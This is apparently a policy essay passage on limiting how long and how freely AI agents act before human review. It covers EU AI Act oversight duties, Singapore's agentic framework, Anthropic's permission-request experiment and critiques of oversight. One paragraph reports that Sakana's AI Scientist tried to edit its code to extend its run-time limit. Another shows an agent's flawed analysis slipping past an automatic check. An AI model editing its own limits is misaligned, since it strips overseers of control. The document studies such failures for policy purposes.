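Outcomes usually become clearer with time, while the evidence of how an agent decided tends to decay. For this reason, Han includes the time between decision and audit in the definition of the gap. A bank whose borrowers default after two years needs records that last at least that long, or it will learn that the agent made mistakes without being able to find out why. Han's studies show how decisions become impossible to reproduce, but they don't test whether a ceiling on authority would reduce a bank's losses.

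### What do the rules require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Article 14 sets no limit on how long a system may run and doesn't mention how soon its results become known.

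These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, that part will apply from August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives a standards committee time to spell out how companies can comply. Those standards could be more specific about timing than the Act is.

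Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tells organisations to consider how severe and how likely an agent's mistakes would be. Severity depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. The framework recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that organisations regularly audit whether this approval still works, for example by monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

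The framework describes how the software company Dayos applied similar ideas to IT support requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Two weeks may be too long to wait for some of the automated requests, such as those for access to systems. An engineer can withdraw access granted by mistake, but someone may already have copied the data.

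IMDA doesn't list feedback delay as a risk factor in its framework. It comes closest to limiting the length of a run when it advises organisations not to leave OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, unsupervised "for extended periods", which it doesn't define.

The US standards agency NIST raises the question of timing more directly. For its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the agency held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. The report sets no rules, but it lists how often to monitor a deployed system as an open question, along with who should do the monitoring and how much of it can be automated.

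### The case against formal caps

The best evidence against requiring frequent approvals comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and testers caught six of those, so adding human approval would hardly have helped.

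Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. The 97% approval rate in real use is weaker evidence, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

In its February study, Anthropic argued that a rule requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

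These are good objections to frequent approvals, but a company could instead cap autonomy by letting an agent finish a substantial piece of work and then reviewing it once. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions, though they may also just disagree with plans more often. The automatic check is a useful limit too, but it looks for dangerous commands, so it wouldn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong job applicants.

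Another objection is that a cap can create oversight that doesn't work in practice. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that people can intervene effectively only if they know what an agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers often provide a pause button without meeting these conditions. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. A supervisor who has to approve such work every hour, without time to understand it, may take the blame for failures they can't prevent.

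Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. Researchers found the mistake only by examining how the agent had reached its answer.

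A hard time limit can fail too. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments run by Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist, exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A time limit therefore has to be enforced by something the agent can't change.

Companies could improve oversight instead of abandoning limits. Passi and Singh want agents to have deliberate points of friction, and companies to give supervisors enough time, training and authority. A cap on how long an agent runs could help. If a reviewer can properly examine two hours of an agent's work in an afternoon, the company has a reason to stop the agent after two hours.

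Good cues can also make reviews quicker. In the same laboratory, a researcher checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. But the plot can still look right when an agent has shifted every label by one video frame, so this check also misses some errors.

Better agents may make human review harder. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as an AI system does more of the thinking, the person reviewing it has less first-hand knowledge of the work and misses more of its mistakes. If so, a company would need to test its reviewers from time to time, for instance by planting errors as Anthropic did, because a reviewer who was effective last year may not be now.

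Caps can also prevent useful work. Anthropic reports that users of its automatic check on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes), although more productive teams may have adopted the check first, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning, which a one-hour cap would make impossible unless somebody stayed up. This is a strong objection to limiting hours alone. If an agent can't affect anything outside its test environment until someone has reviewed its work, an eight-hour run may expose the company to no more harm than a one-hour run. A cap on what takes effect before review would still allow Nuro's overnight runs.

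Competition makes any voluntary limit harder to keep. A company that waits for results before expanding an agent's authority may lose customers to one that doesn't. Passi and Singh observe that the market often rewards agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect. Employees can also get around a strict limit. The payroll company Gusto adopted Anthropic's automatic check partly because tiresome permission requests were tempting its engineers to switch off the checks altogether.

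Supporters of formal limits can answer that competition is the reason to have them. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies keep the gains from agents they can't verify while other people bear some of the harm, so companies may choose more autonomy than is good for everyone else. A shared rule removes the advantage of being less careful, at least among the companies it covers. But governments feel the same pressure. The EU delayed the oversight duties it had set for hiring and lending systems by 16 months, in a law meant to reduce the burden of regulation.
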